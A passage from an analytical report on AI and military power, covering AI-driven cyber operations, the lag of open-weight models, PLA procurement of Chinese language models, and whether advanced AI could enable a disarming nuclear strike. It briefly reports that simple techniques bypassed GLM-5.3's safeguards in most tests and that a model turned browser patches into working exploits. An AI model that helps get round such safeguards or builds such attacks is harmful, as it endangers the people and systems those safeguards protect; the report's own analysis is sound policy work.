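American officials mostly describe cyber operations as support for other forces. Speaking about the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Paul Lyons of the Pentagon's cyber policy office said cyber could "create conditions that are favorable to the warfighter" and lower the risk to the troops (*Massive AI Budget Hike Signals Pentagon Shift to More Offensive Cyber Missions*). The raid still needed aircraft and soldiers. Just before its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, but Ukraine found other ways to communicate and kept fighting.

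The effects of cyberattacks tend to be temporary because the victim still has the equipment. A bombed power station may take years to rebuild, but engineers can often restart a hacked one the same day. The victim also learns from the attack and fixes the weakness it exploited, so the attacker may not be able to repeat it.

Agents could weaken this argument by attacking many places at once. If a country has five repair teams and each needs six hours to restore a site, an attack that disables one site cuts its power for six hours. An attack that disables 100 leaves the last site without power for 120 hours, or five days. Before 2026, few states could have prepared 100 such attacks together, because each needed its own skilled team. With agents, states would still need access to all 100 sites and enough knowledge of each, but the number of hackers might no longer limit them.

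Five days without power would not usually make a country surrender, but it could matter a great deal in a war that depended on who arrived first. Sutton told Congress that China was placing disruptive software inside American critical infrastructure in advance, which would let it disrupt military logistics and delay deployments. In a fight over an island, a week's delay might settle the outcome even if every computer worked again the following week. For nuclear command systems, a failure of minutes might matter. So far, no cyber operation has had a decisive effect on a war, with or without AI, but the cases all come from a time when skilled people were scarce.

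### Defenders with the same models

A model that can find software flaws for attackers can also help owners find and fix them. Organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Emil Michael of the Pentagon wanted to use such models on government networks, rural hospitals and water plants so that their owners could patch them "before adversaries get the same ability" (Defense One, 2026).

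Defenders have some natural advantages. They can give a model the full source code and a map of the network, both of which an attacker has to discover, and can run it every day without hiding. Breaking Defense (2026) suggests that AI might favour defenders after decades in which attackers had the advantage, though opinions differ. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, has made defensive AI one of his office's top priorities. The Army's Project Griffin, which is meant to produce agents for defending its networks, attracted more than 100 proposals.

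Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that models discover weaknesses faster than organisations can repair them. A published fix can also help attackers until users install it, because it reveals where the flaw was. *Open-weight models*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, lists an October experiment in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The attacks covered six releases and cost roughly $1,000 per release.

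The balance will therefore vary a lot between defenders. A large technology company can patch its servers within hours and may end up safer than before. A water plant with old control software and no security staff will probably be in more danger, as will a warship whose computers get updates only in port. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

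Better defence also makes offensive capability expire sooner. An intelligence agency that finds an unknown flaw can report it for repair or keep it for an attack. Keeping it made more sense when nobody else was likely to find it for years. If thousands of defenders run similar models over the same software, they may find and fix the flaw before the agency has used it.

### A lead of about six months

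Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot withdraw it or enforce its safeguards. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier on a combined measure of cyber ability. In May, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of only four months in general ability.

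Other estimates are similar. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Chinese model, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as Mythos 5, from June, on three new cyber ranges. That is a five-month lag, although neither model could finish the institute's hardest range.

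Lyptus Research found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need, had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). At that rate, a model with a lead of six to seven months can handle tasks 2.1 to 2.3 times as long. Even a small lead can matter at a threshold, as with Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never got through but its successor completed every time.

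AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for organisations with access to the closed ones to repair their systems before everyone else has similar tools. The Glasswing partners had about five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and Anthropic's report that GLM-5.3 had comparable strengths. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer and benefits from the comparison, but Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* also argues that nobody can now confine strong hacking ability to trusted users.

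Six months is a short exclusive period for a military that wants to attack. If adopting a model took as long as it took to get ChatGPT onto the Pentagon's portal, the whole period would be used up. The leader stays ahead if it keeps replacing its models, which helps explain why a senior NSA official wants access to "all" of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). But the leader has to adopt each model within weeks, while its opponents' defences improve on the same schedule.

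The measured lag may overstate how long a rival has to wait, because it can use a frontier model directly instead of waiting for a comparable free one, as the Chinese group did with Claude in 2025. But downloading a model doesn't give a state access to an enemy's network or staff who know how to use that access. Those take years to build, so an established cyber power's lead over a newcomer should last much longer than six months. The model matters more between two powers that already have both, such as the United States and China, and neither can count on having the better one for long.

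## The Chinese military's use of commercial language models

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can choose from several good Chinese language models. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi all come in open-weight versions, which a unit can run on a closed military network without the supplier's permission. If access to a model were the main obstacle, the PLA should be well on its way to a system like Maven. Public records show that the PLA has been trying to buy AI built on these models since at least October 2024, but the records contain very little about what ordinary units have received.

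### What the PLA has asked for

Most of the evidence comes from procurement notices, in which a military unit describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. The examples in the table come from two sources. McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, draws on three years of notices. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises records that two committees of the US House of Representatives cited in November.

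| Date | Models named | What the unit wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | A model for an office network, which staff could adapt |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range with "intelligent attack" functions |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek, Qwen | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, flight path analysis and image comparison |
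| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Models on a network with no internet access, for writing software and building agents |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |

Much of this resembles Claude's work in Maven, which was mostly reading, sorting and drafting. Some requests go further. McFaul and Bresnick also found a notice for a DeepSeek system to control a group of unmanned vehicles, and another for a model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. The House committees cite a July notice for a cyber range that uses the same phrases as the March 2025 notice, so the two may belong to a single project.

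The 16 chips are enough to run and adapt an open model, but far too few to train a frontier model. The PLA appears to rely on commercial laboratories for the models themselves, as the Pentagon does.

### Thousands of requests and no count of systems

The largest collection of PLA procurement requests contains more than 9,000 from 2023 and 2024. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, found that most of those for command, intelligence and targeting had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. They found no requests for major weapons systems. They conclude that many of the requests were for prototypes or trial purchases, and that the PLA probably didn't expect every one to succeed.

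| What researchers counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for AI of any kind | 2023–24 | More than 9,000 |
| Contract awards for AI of any kind | 2023–24 | 2,857 |
| Mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records | February to May 2025 | More than 150, with duplicates |
| Likely attempts to buy generative AI for intelligence work | August 2024 to April 2025 | 3, plus 15 unconfirmed |
| Language-model systems that ordinary units use | Any | No public count |

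The award figure comes from CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. It equals 32 percent of the number of requests, but that may not be the share of requests the PLA filled. CSET compiled the two sets separately, and an award made in early 2023 may be for a request from 2022.

The figures for DeepSeek and for intelligence work come from *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI (models that produce text or images), but could connect only three projects to intelligence with any confidence. One buyer wanted a model to analyse internet data and write reports. Another wanted early warning of infectious diseases. The third, a state shipbuilder's research institute, wanted tools to process technical documents and apparently meant to use OpenAI's technology.

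Other counts of DeepSeek notices are lower. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that named DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Cheung and Lau (2025) counted "dozens" over six months. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. The PLA's purchasing platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, so even 100 DeepSeek notices would be one in 45,000.

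That tiny share is only weak evidence that the PLA rarely uses DeepSeek, because a unit with its own server can download the model for free without posting a notice. Counting by name also misses models that a contractor has renamed. For example, DataExa, a Chinese defence contractor, sells a "Tianji military large model" whose intelligence chatbot appears to run on a version of GLM.

The few reports of actual use describe noncombat work. Notebookcheck, a technology site relaying Chinese media, reported that PLA hospitals and support units were using DeepSeek. The contractor TRS lists two military universities among the customers for its intelligence model. A leading designer of Chinese fighter jets said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. The House committees identified no live operation that had used DeepSeek.

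Haver judges that the PLA "very likely" adopted DeepSeek rapidly in early 2025. The first notice naming DeepSeek appeared in February, a month after the company released R1, but this shows only that the PLA was quick to request its models. Cheung and Lau's description of adoption as "nascent" fits the evidence better. By the standards used for the American cases, the models are usable for support work, but there is no public proof that the PLA has fielded them in combat units. The Maven Smart System, by comparison, has more than 100,000 users.

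### Small models trained on American ones

Chinese military researchers have also used American models that they cannot download. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) says Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that describe distillation. In distillation, researchers train a small model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. The small model is cheaper to run and needs no connection to the stronger model's developer.

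In a 2025 paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They therefore trained a Chinese model on OpenAI's GPT-3.5's summaries of software code, and designed it to run entirely inside military networks. GPT-3.5 was more than two years old by then, so a model well behind the frontier was apparently good enough to produce the training data.

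Other researchers used distillation to shrink vision models. A 2024 paper from the National University of Defence Technology described one small enough to run on a drone, which could then keep analysing video after losing its radio link. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. These are useful steps, but a simulation doesn't have an enemy using decoys and jamming to defeat the software.

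One patent gives a good idea of the work that a downloaded model leaves undone. A research academy belonging to Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, applied in 2024 to patent a way of adapting GLM's predecessor, ChatGLM, for intelligence analysis. Haver describes the process:

1. Staff collect material from public sources, human agents, intercepted signals, maps and technical intelligence.
2. They organise each kind of material in a suitable structure, such as a network of contacts for reports from agents.
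3. They build nine datasets from it, on subjects such as tactics and intelligence reports.
4. Military specialists filter, correct and periodically update the examples that will teach the model its tasks.
5. Engineers train the model on these examples and write standard prompts for each kind of analyst.

The academy claims the result would support every stage of intelligence work. China granted the patent in May 2025, but a patent protects a method and doesn't prove that anyone has collected the data. The first four steps are mostly slow work by people with security clearances, and a better version of GLM would not remove those steps.

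### The obstacles Chinese writers describe

Chinese military writers share many complaints with their American counterparts. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) examined 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by officers, defence engineers and academics.

Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the Chinese military still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and some writers doubted that data from exercises could substitute for real combat data, because exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Others pointed out that deception makes even real combat data hard to label correctly.

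The writers also worried about collecting and transmitting the data. A senior figure in China's sensor industry judged the industry's products well below the best foreign ones, and others identified underwater sensors as a weakness. Drones produce more video than many military links can carry, and an enemy can jam those links. Long-range data links to underwater vehicles are nearly impossible.

Writers said that China lacked standards for testing intelligent weapons, and that nobody could test such a weapon in every situation it might face. They feared that a system whose reasoning nobody could explain might attack civilians or friendly troops, or start an escalation that neither side wanted. Most thought the United States was ahead.

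Bresnick selected these 59 articles from a set of 130 because they discussed obstacles, so the selection is not evidence of how common such worries are. Many of the writers had no access to secret programmes. Their views are still informative, because criticising the PLA in print can damage a career and they were writing for colleagues who would recognise a false claim.

Senior officers' attachment to the way they already fight is an obstacle in the United States, but it may be weaker in China. Chinese leaders doubt their officers' judgement, and Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to compensate. The army's newspaper has long assured officers that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks that assurance may no longer hold. Pressure from the top could speed up adoption,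 but it could also lead officers to report success with tools that don't work, as American units did with the Shadow drone.

### What has changed since 2024

The articles in Bresnick's study all predate DeepSeek, and almost all predate ChatGPT. The biggest change since then is that China now has strong language models of its own. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee wrote that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cyber operations.

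Better models ease some of the old problems. A current model can transcribe paper records, sort them and translate foreign documents, so the way the navy keeps its records now matters less. It can also help make up for the shortage of skilled analysts. It cannot supply data from a war China hasn't fought, improve a sonar or transmit video through jamming.

The doubts about trust have become more specific. According to Cheung and Lau, researchers at a PLA artillery academy wrote in 2025 that the full R1 model was too big for small unmanned vehicles, while a lighter alternative sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Defence institutes found in their evaluations that response times fluctuated and that results were hard to reproduce on a disrupted network. The samples were too small to support firm conclusions. These complaints are more useful than the general ones of 2022 because they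 come from people who have studied particular models for specific jobs.

The uses described in the notices also seem to have shifted from an office network in 2024 to command servers and agents in 2026. Seven examples are too few to establish a trend, especially because the researchers who published them were looking for worrying examples.

### Jet engines and downloadable files

The best-known argument that China will find American military technology hard to copy was written with fighter jets in mind. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) contrasts China with Imperial Germany, which managed to build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. China has had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters, despite global trade and cyber-espionage. The paper attributes this to the far greater complexity of modern weapons. Much of the knowledge needed to build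 them is in the experience of engineers and organisations, so a spy can't get it by stealing the plans.

Small errors matter a great deal in fighter aircraft. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) describes a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure as unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that were the chance on each flight, 100 such fighters flying 200 times a year would have about 20 engine failures a year. By contrast, a language model that got only one summary in a thousand wrong would be a great success.

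One counterargument is that AI spreads more easily than engines. A 2026 Modern War Institute article questions whether American breakthroughs in AI will bring a lasting, exclusive military advantage, unlike earlier technologies, which took rivals years or decades to reproduce. Michael Horowitz made a related point in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), comparing AI to electricity or the combustion engine more than to a particular weapon. *Mind the Gap* (2024) warns that widely available commercial models can spread surveillance and targeting capabilities.

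Open weights make the reply stronger than it was in 2018. A country that downloads a model has an identical copy and doesn't have to imitate it. This removes the Gillis' barriers to imitation for the model, but not for the equipment and organisation around it. For example, a system like Maven depends on connections to data sources, which a language model's weights don't include. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that distillation is eroding the American lead, but concedes that access to a frontier model is "only a necessary condition" for an operational advantage.

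Some software is also hard to copy. The Gillis listed aerospace software engineering alongside engines as an area in which China lagged. Software that flies an aircraft or guides a missile needs long testing with the machine it controls, much as an engine does. If the combined argument is right, language models will spread quickly through offices, where a person can correct a bad translation, and slowly into systems that direct weapons. The notices fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence for it because the PLA would probably keep its most sensitive projects secret.

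AI may weaken Gillis's argument. The PLA's May 2026 notice asked for models that could write software and build agents. If such agents can write much of the code that connects sensors to headquarters, the PLA could also download some of the know-how that used to come from experienced engineers. Its engineers would still need access to the equipment and realistic trials to find out whether the code worked.

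Horowitz also worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs first but China will adopt them faster (ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*). The Chinese deadlines of three to six months give this some support, since the US Replicator program had two years. But most of those deadlines are for small projects and prototypes, which Americans can also produce quickly, as they did for the US Air Force's battle-planning tests.

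### What a notice can prove

A procurement notice proves that somebody in the PLA wanted a system and expected to pay for it, and an award proves that a company won the work. Neither proves that the company delivered the system, that it worked or that soldiers kept using it. The US Replicator program delivered far less than its announcements suggested.

Companies' descriptions of their own products are also weak evidence of fielded capability. DataExa claims that its model supports more than 70 military uses, including commanding in combat and coordinating swarms. Haver, who did not try to verify the technical claims, warns that sellers have an incentive to exaggerate.

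The public notices are also an unrepresentative sample. The PLA publishes them partly to attract companies that have never worked with it, so they probably include too many experiments and too few sensitive projects. A Chinese equivalent of Maven could be in daily use without appearing in any of them, and dozens of the prototypes may have since been abandoned without any public record. Other researchers can't easily check the largest collection, because the notices are no longer online and CSET has not cited them individually.

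Later purchases would be better evidence of actual use than first requests. If the unit that wanted DeepSeek for translation in August 2025 pays for maintenance and more user accounts two years later, its staff are probably using the system. Training courses for ordinary soldiers would be even stronger evidence, because an army has little reason to teach thousands of people to use a prototype.

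## Whether advanced AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

A nuclear-armed state that is losing a war can still threaten to destroy its enemy's cities. The United States, China and Russia can all do this. An AI advantage over any of them can therefore be decisive only if it removes the threat or makes the rival give way despite it. No current AI system does either. Claims that AI could do so are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

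### Wonder weapons and decisive advantage

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, put "wonder weapons" first among five security problems that AGI might cause. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that such a weapon might appear suddenly and give its first owner a decisive advantage. His example was an AI so good at finding flaws in enemy networks that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to strike back by cyber means. The enemy would still have its nuclear missiles. Mitre also said that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first.

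Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes much further. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat Iraq's huge army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence could give the same superiority, and that if AI improves itself fast enough, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find the submarines, tiny drones would sabotage the missiles and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

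In the Gulf War, however, the coalition's lead was in weapons that its troops already had and knew how to use, whereas the lead of months that Aschenbrenner describes is in AI models. He mentions "many frictions" that could slow things down but doesn't estimate them. His other comparison, with Israel's defence against about 300 Iranian missiles, weakens his argument. He reports that the defenders stopped 99 percent, which means about three got through, and three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities.

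*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a lead in AI could become military dominance. Once AI can do AI research, a small lead may grow quickly. The leader can then interfere with its rivals' AI projects, build an economic and industrial advantage, and turn that into a military one. Delaney calls the result a "decisive strategic advantage", defined as unrivalled dominance over militarily outmatched competitors.

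Delaney collects arguments for and against the idea that advanced AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival, without endorsing them all. The main argument against is that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, and that an attempt might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Delaney estimates a 70 percent probability that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, which is different from the probability that China would actually lose it.

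Writers also disagree about how much a state can lose in defeating a rival and still count as having a decisive advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect the winner to neutralise its opponents with little or no loss. Delaney's definition allows for a victory with heavy losses, perhaps with some risk to American cities. A state that could defeat China but would lose three cities has a decisive advantage only under Delaney's definition, and its leaders would probably never use it.

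### Five steps to a disarming strike

A nuclear power relies for protection on its second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating one. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might undermine this capability. The table divides the attacker's task into five steps.

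| Step | What better AI could supply | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find every submarine | Faint patterns in sonar, magnetic and satellite data | Sensors covering tens of millions of square miles of ocean |
| Find every mobile launcher | Faster searches of images and intercepted signals | Constant satellite coverage, including at night and through cloud |
| Strike them all together | Schedules, routes and missile designs | Accurate weapons within minutes of every target, and rehearsed crews |
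| Block the enemy's command | Software flaws and malware | Access to isolated networks, and weapons against bunkers and aircraft |
| Stop what is left | Better tracking and recognition of decoys | Thousands of interceptors, and honest data about the decoys |

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine sonar with magnetic readings and satellite images of their slight surface wakes, but somebody has to build and place the sensors. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a disarming strike could become realistic by the mid-2030s. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes large constellations of radar satellites and of laser satellites that can detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear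 weather. Because the satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, he also proposes underwater drones to follow it. The defender could confuse the drones by playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers.

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Better software could shrink the search area without new satellites, and a rival might not notice the improvement. In a crisis, the trucks move between tunnels and other hiding places, often at night. Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that most of them sit in known garrisons in peacetime. In a surprise attack, the attacker would therefore need to find only a few submarines at sea.

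The attacker would have to hit every target before the enemy could launch. Pimpale calculates that missiles fired from submarines near the enemy's coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while the enemy's leaders would need more than 15 to assess the warning and order a response. AI should be very good at scheduling such an attack, but it can't supply the submarines and missiles, or crews able to carry out the schedule on their first attempt.

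Software could help most in blocking the enemy's command, since frontier models can already take over simulated company networks, though only those without a security team defending them. But the American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union's Cold War system Perimeter was designed to trigger retaliation automatically if the leadership appeared to be dead.

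Missile defence is currently far too weak to stop the warheads that survive a disarming strike. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, six interceptors have about a 99 percent chance of stopping one warhead (1 − 0.45⁶). All 44 could therefore reliably stop only seven warheads, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200.

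### The odds of missing nothing

Small failure rates add up quickly over a whole arsenal. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is about 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰). The enemy would probably have at least one weapon left to use.

| Success rate on each target | Chance of missing none of 100 | Average number missed |
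|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

Real failures would be correlated. If the attacker has the wrong idea of what a submarine sounds like, it may miss every submarine. In the extreme case, where all 100 attacks succeed or fail together, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of complete success and a 1 percent chance of destroying nothing. Correlation therefore makes a perfect strike more likely but a failure much worse.

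A good missile defence would help the attacker a lot if each missed target launched only one warhead. Stopping 90 percent of those warheads would raise the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed from 37 to 90 percent. But if the missed target were a submarine with 200 warheads, about 20 would still get through.

The attacker also has to know its success rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that a method works at least 99.9 percent of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. An attacker could practise tracking its own submarines, or check its guesses about a rival's submarines when they return to port, but it could not rehearse the whole attack.

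### Fearon's argument

The political scientist James Fearon bases his case against a disarming strike partly on this lack of testing, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). His argument is meant to cover superintelligence as well as AGI, but he does not assume that AI has unlimited powers, because nobody can plan against an opponent that can do anything. Some limits apply to any intelligence. For example, if a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, no computer can know the result before the order goes out, because it lacks the information.

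Fearon argues that a state could escape retaliation only with a successful disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time. AI could simulate them, but the simulation would depend on guesses about what the enemy is hiding, so Fearon can't see how an AI, however intelligent, could reliably estimate the chance of success. Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that combining the sensor data may be impossible for any computer, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

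The defender also has many countermeasures, many of which are cheap and need no advanced AI. It can build decoys, isolate its command networks more strictly and authenticate orders with printed tables of random codes. It can program its missiles before launch, so that they need no later signals that an enemy could hijack. If missile defence became nearly perfect, the defender could send bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them into the attacker's cities in advance. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

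A state with superior AI might make demands instead of attacking. Fearon responds that nuclear weapons turned serious conflicts between major powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, into auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet American superiority has not given Washington any noticeable ability to make the Kim government stop developing nuclear weapons. A government facing its own overthrow would presumably accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

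The point about testing is the hardest to answer, because it applies to any weapon AI might invent. The countermeasures are less reassuring, because Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges not connected to the internet, and a bomb hidden in a foreign city could start a war if discovered. The auction also depends on a government believing that its own weapons would work. If a rival's AI made the government doubt this, it might bid less even if nobody had tested the AI against a real arsenal.

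### A strike that only partly works

A leader might accept an imperfect strike. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 percent would still devastate the United States. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A strike on 300 weapons would leave 30 if it destroyed 90 percent of them and six if it destroyed 98 percent.

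A president would be very unlikely to start a war in peacetime if it meant losing six cities, but might decide differently in a crisis if he or she believed the enemy was about to launch all 300 of its weapons. Fearon thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely, but that the temptation to strike first could make a crisis more dangerous if both sides feared an attack. The ability to destroy most of a rival's arsenal could also make threats more credible. If the rival conceded because it believed it was that vulnerable, the AI would have had a decisive effect without an attack.

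Greater accuracy could weaken another restraint on a disarming strike, the number of people it would kill. Pimpale argues that missiles able to land within metres of a silo could carry much smaller warheads, reducing the expected deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. That figure excludes deaths from any retaliation.

The Cold War provides some evidence of how leaders behave when they have such an advantage. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while only it had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders doubted that the public would tolerate it. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines. According to Pimpale, a secret government study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. No president attempted a disarming strike. Consistent with this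 record, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large technological lead could make such a strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. However, this evidence comes from only a few cautious governments, none of which had a prediction from an AI that the attack would work.

### Cheaper satellites and interceptors

Pimpale's main reply to the sceptics is that the steps in a disarming strike are physically possible but have always been too expensive, and that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. In his illustration, missile defence is uneconomic because stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, but it would become viable if the interceptor cost only $100,000.

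The illustration requires the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold. A tenfold fall would only make it as expensive as the missile, and the other side could still add cheap decoys. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence, but they suggest a smaller saving. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration made up 21 to 22 percent, and providing their products and services made up the remaining 31 to 51 percent. Even if AI eliminated the first two costs, total spending would fall only two- to threefold.

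Pimpale partly answers this by pointing out that design and testing also make up most of the price of components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. A tenfold saving is therefore conceivable if AI makes the whole supply chain cheaper. The effect could be very large, because Pimpale's longer study envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At the prices in his illustration, they would cost $1 trillion before the fall in price and $10 billion after it.

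Time is harder to save than money. If a ten-year programme includes four years of building and trials, it would still take four years even if AI did all the thinking instantly. Pimpale makes a similar point about experiments, and estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike after gaining a large enough lead in AI. He thinks the danger is real, but his estimate is much longer than Aschenbrenner's "mere months".

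Pimpale's assumptions about AI may be too cautious. He expected models to complete multi-day tasks on their own in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the best ones were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Faster progress would make the two-to-five-year period start sooner but would do less to shorten it. The lead in AI would also have to last that long. The United States is currently only months ahead of China, so its lead would have to grow, as Delaney's account of self-improving AI suggests it might. A rival could also eliminate that lead almost immediately by stealing the model.

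### Growing rich instead of attacking

AI could also shift the balance of power through economic growth. Aschenbrenner thinks automated labour could produce growth of tens of percent a year. If one country's economy grew by 30 percent a year for a decade while an equally large rival economy grew by 3 percent, the first would end up about ten times the size of the second (1.3¹⁰ ÷ 1.03¹⁰).

The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia on matters that Russia considers vital. Winter-Levy adds that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power. Fearon thinks wealth mattered more before nuclear weapons, when a state's safety depended on how large an army it could afford.

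Growth could matter in less direct ways. A country ten times as rich could afford the satellites and interceptors for a disarming strike even if AI never made them cheaper. It could also advance by "salami-slicing", which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists as a way to avoid retaliation. For example, the richer state might win over a rival's allies, then cut off some of its trade, then restrict its satellites. No single loss would be worth a nuclear war, but together they could leave the rival much weaker. The richer state wouldn't need to locate the rival's submarines, but the method is slow and dangerous because the rival could respond by taking small nuclear risks of its own.

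In a 2025 LawAI article, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib conclude that nuclear deterrence is the most important element of the AGI race, more important than AGI itself. As long as deterrence holds, a nuclear power that loses the race suffers a serious setback but probably keeps its independence. Aschenbrenner's fears become much more plausible if deterrence fails.

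### Decisive effects in conventional war

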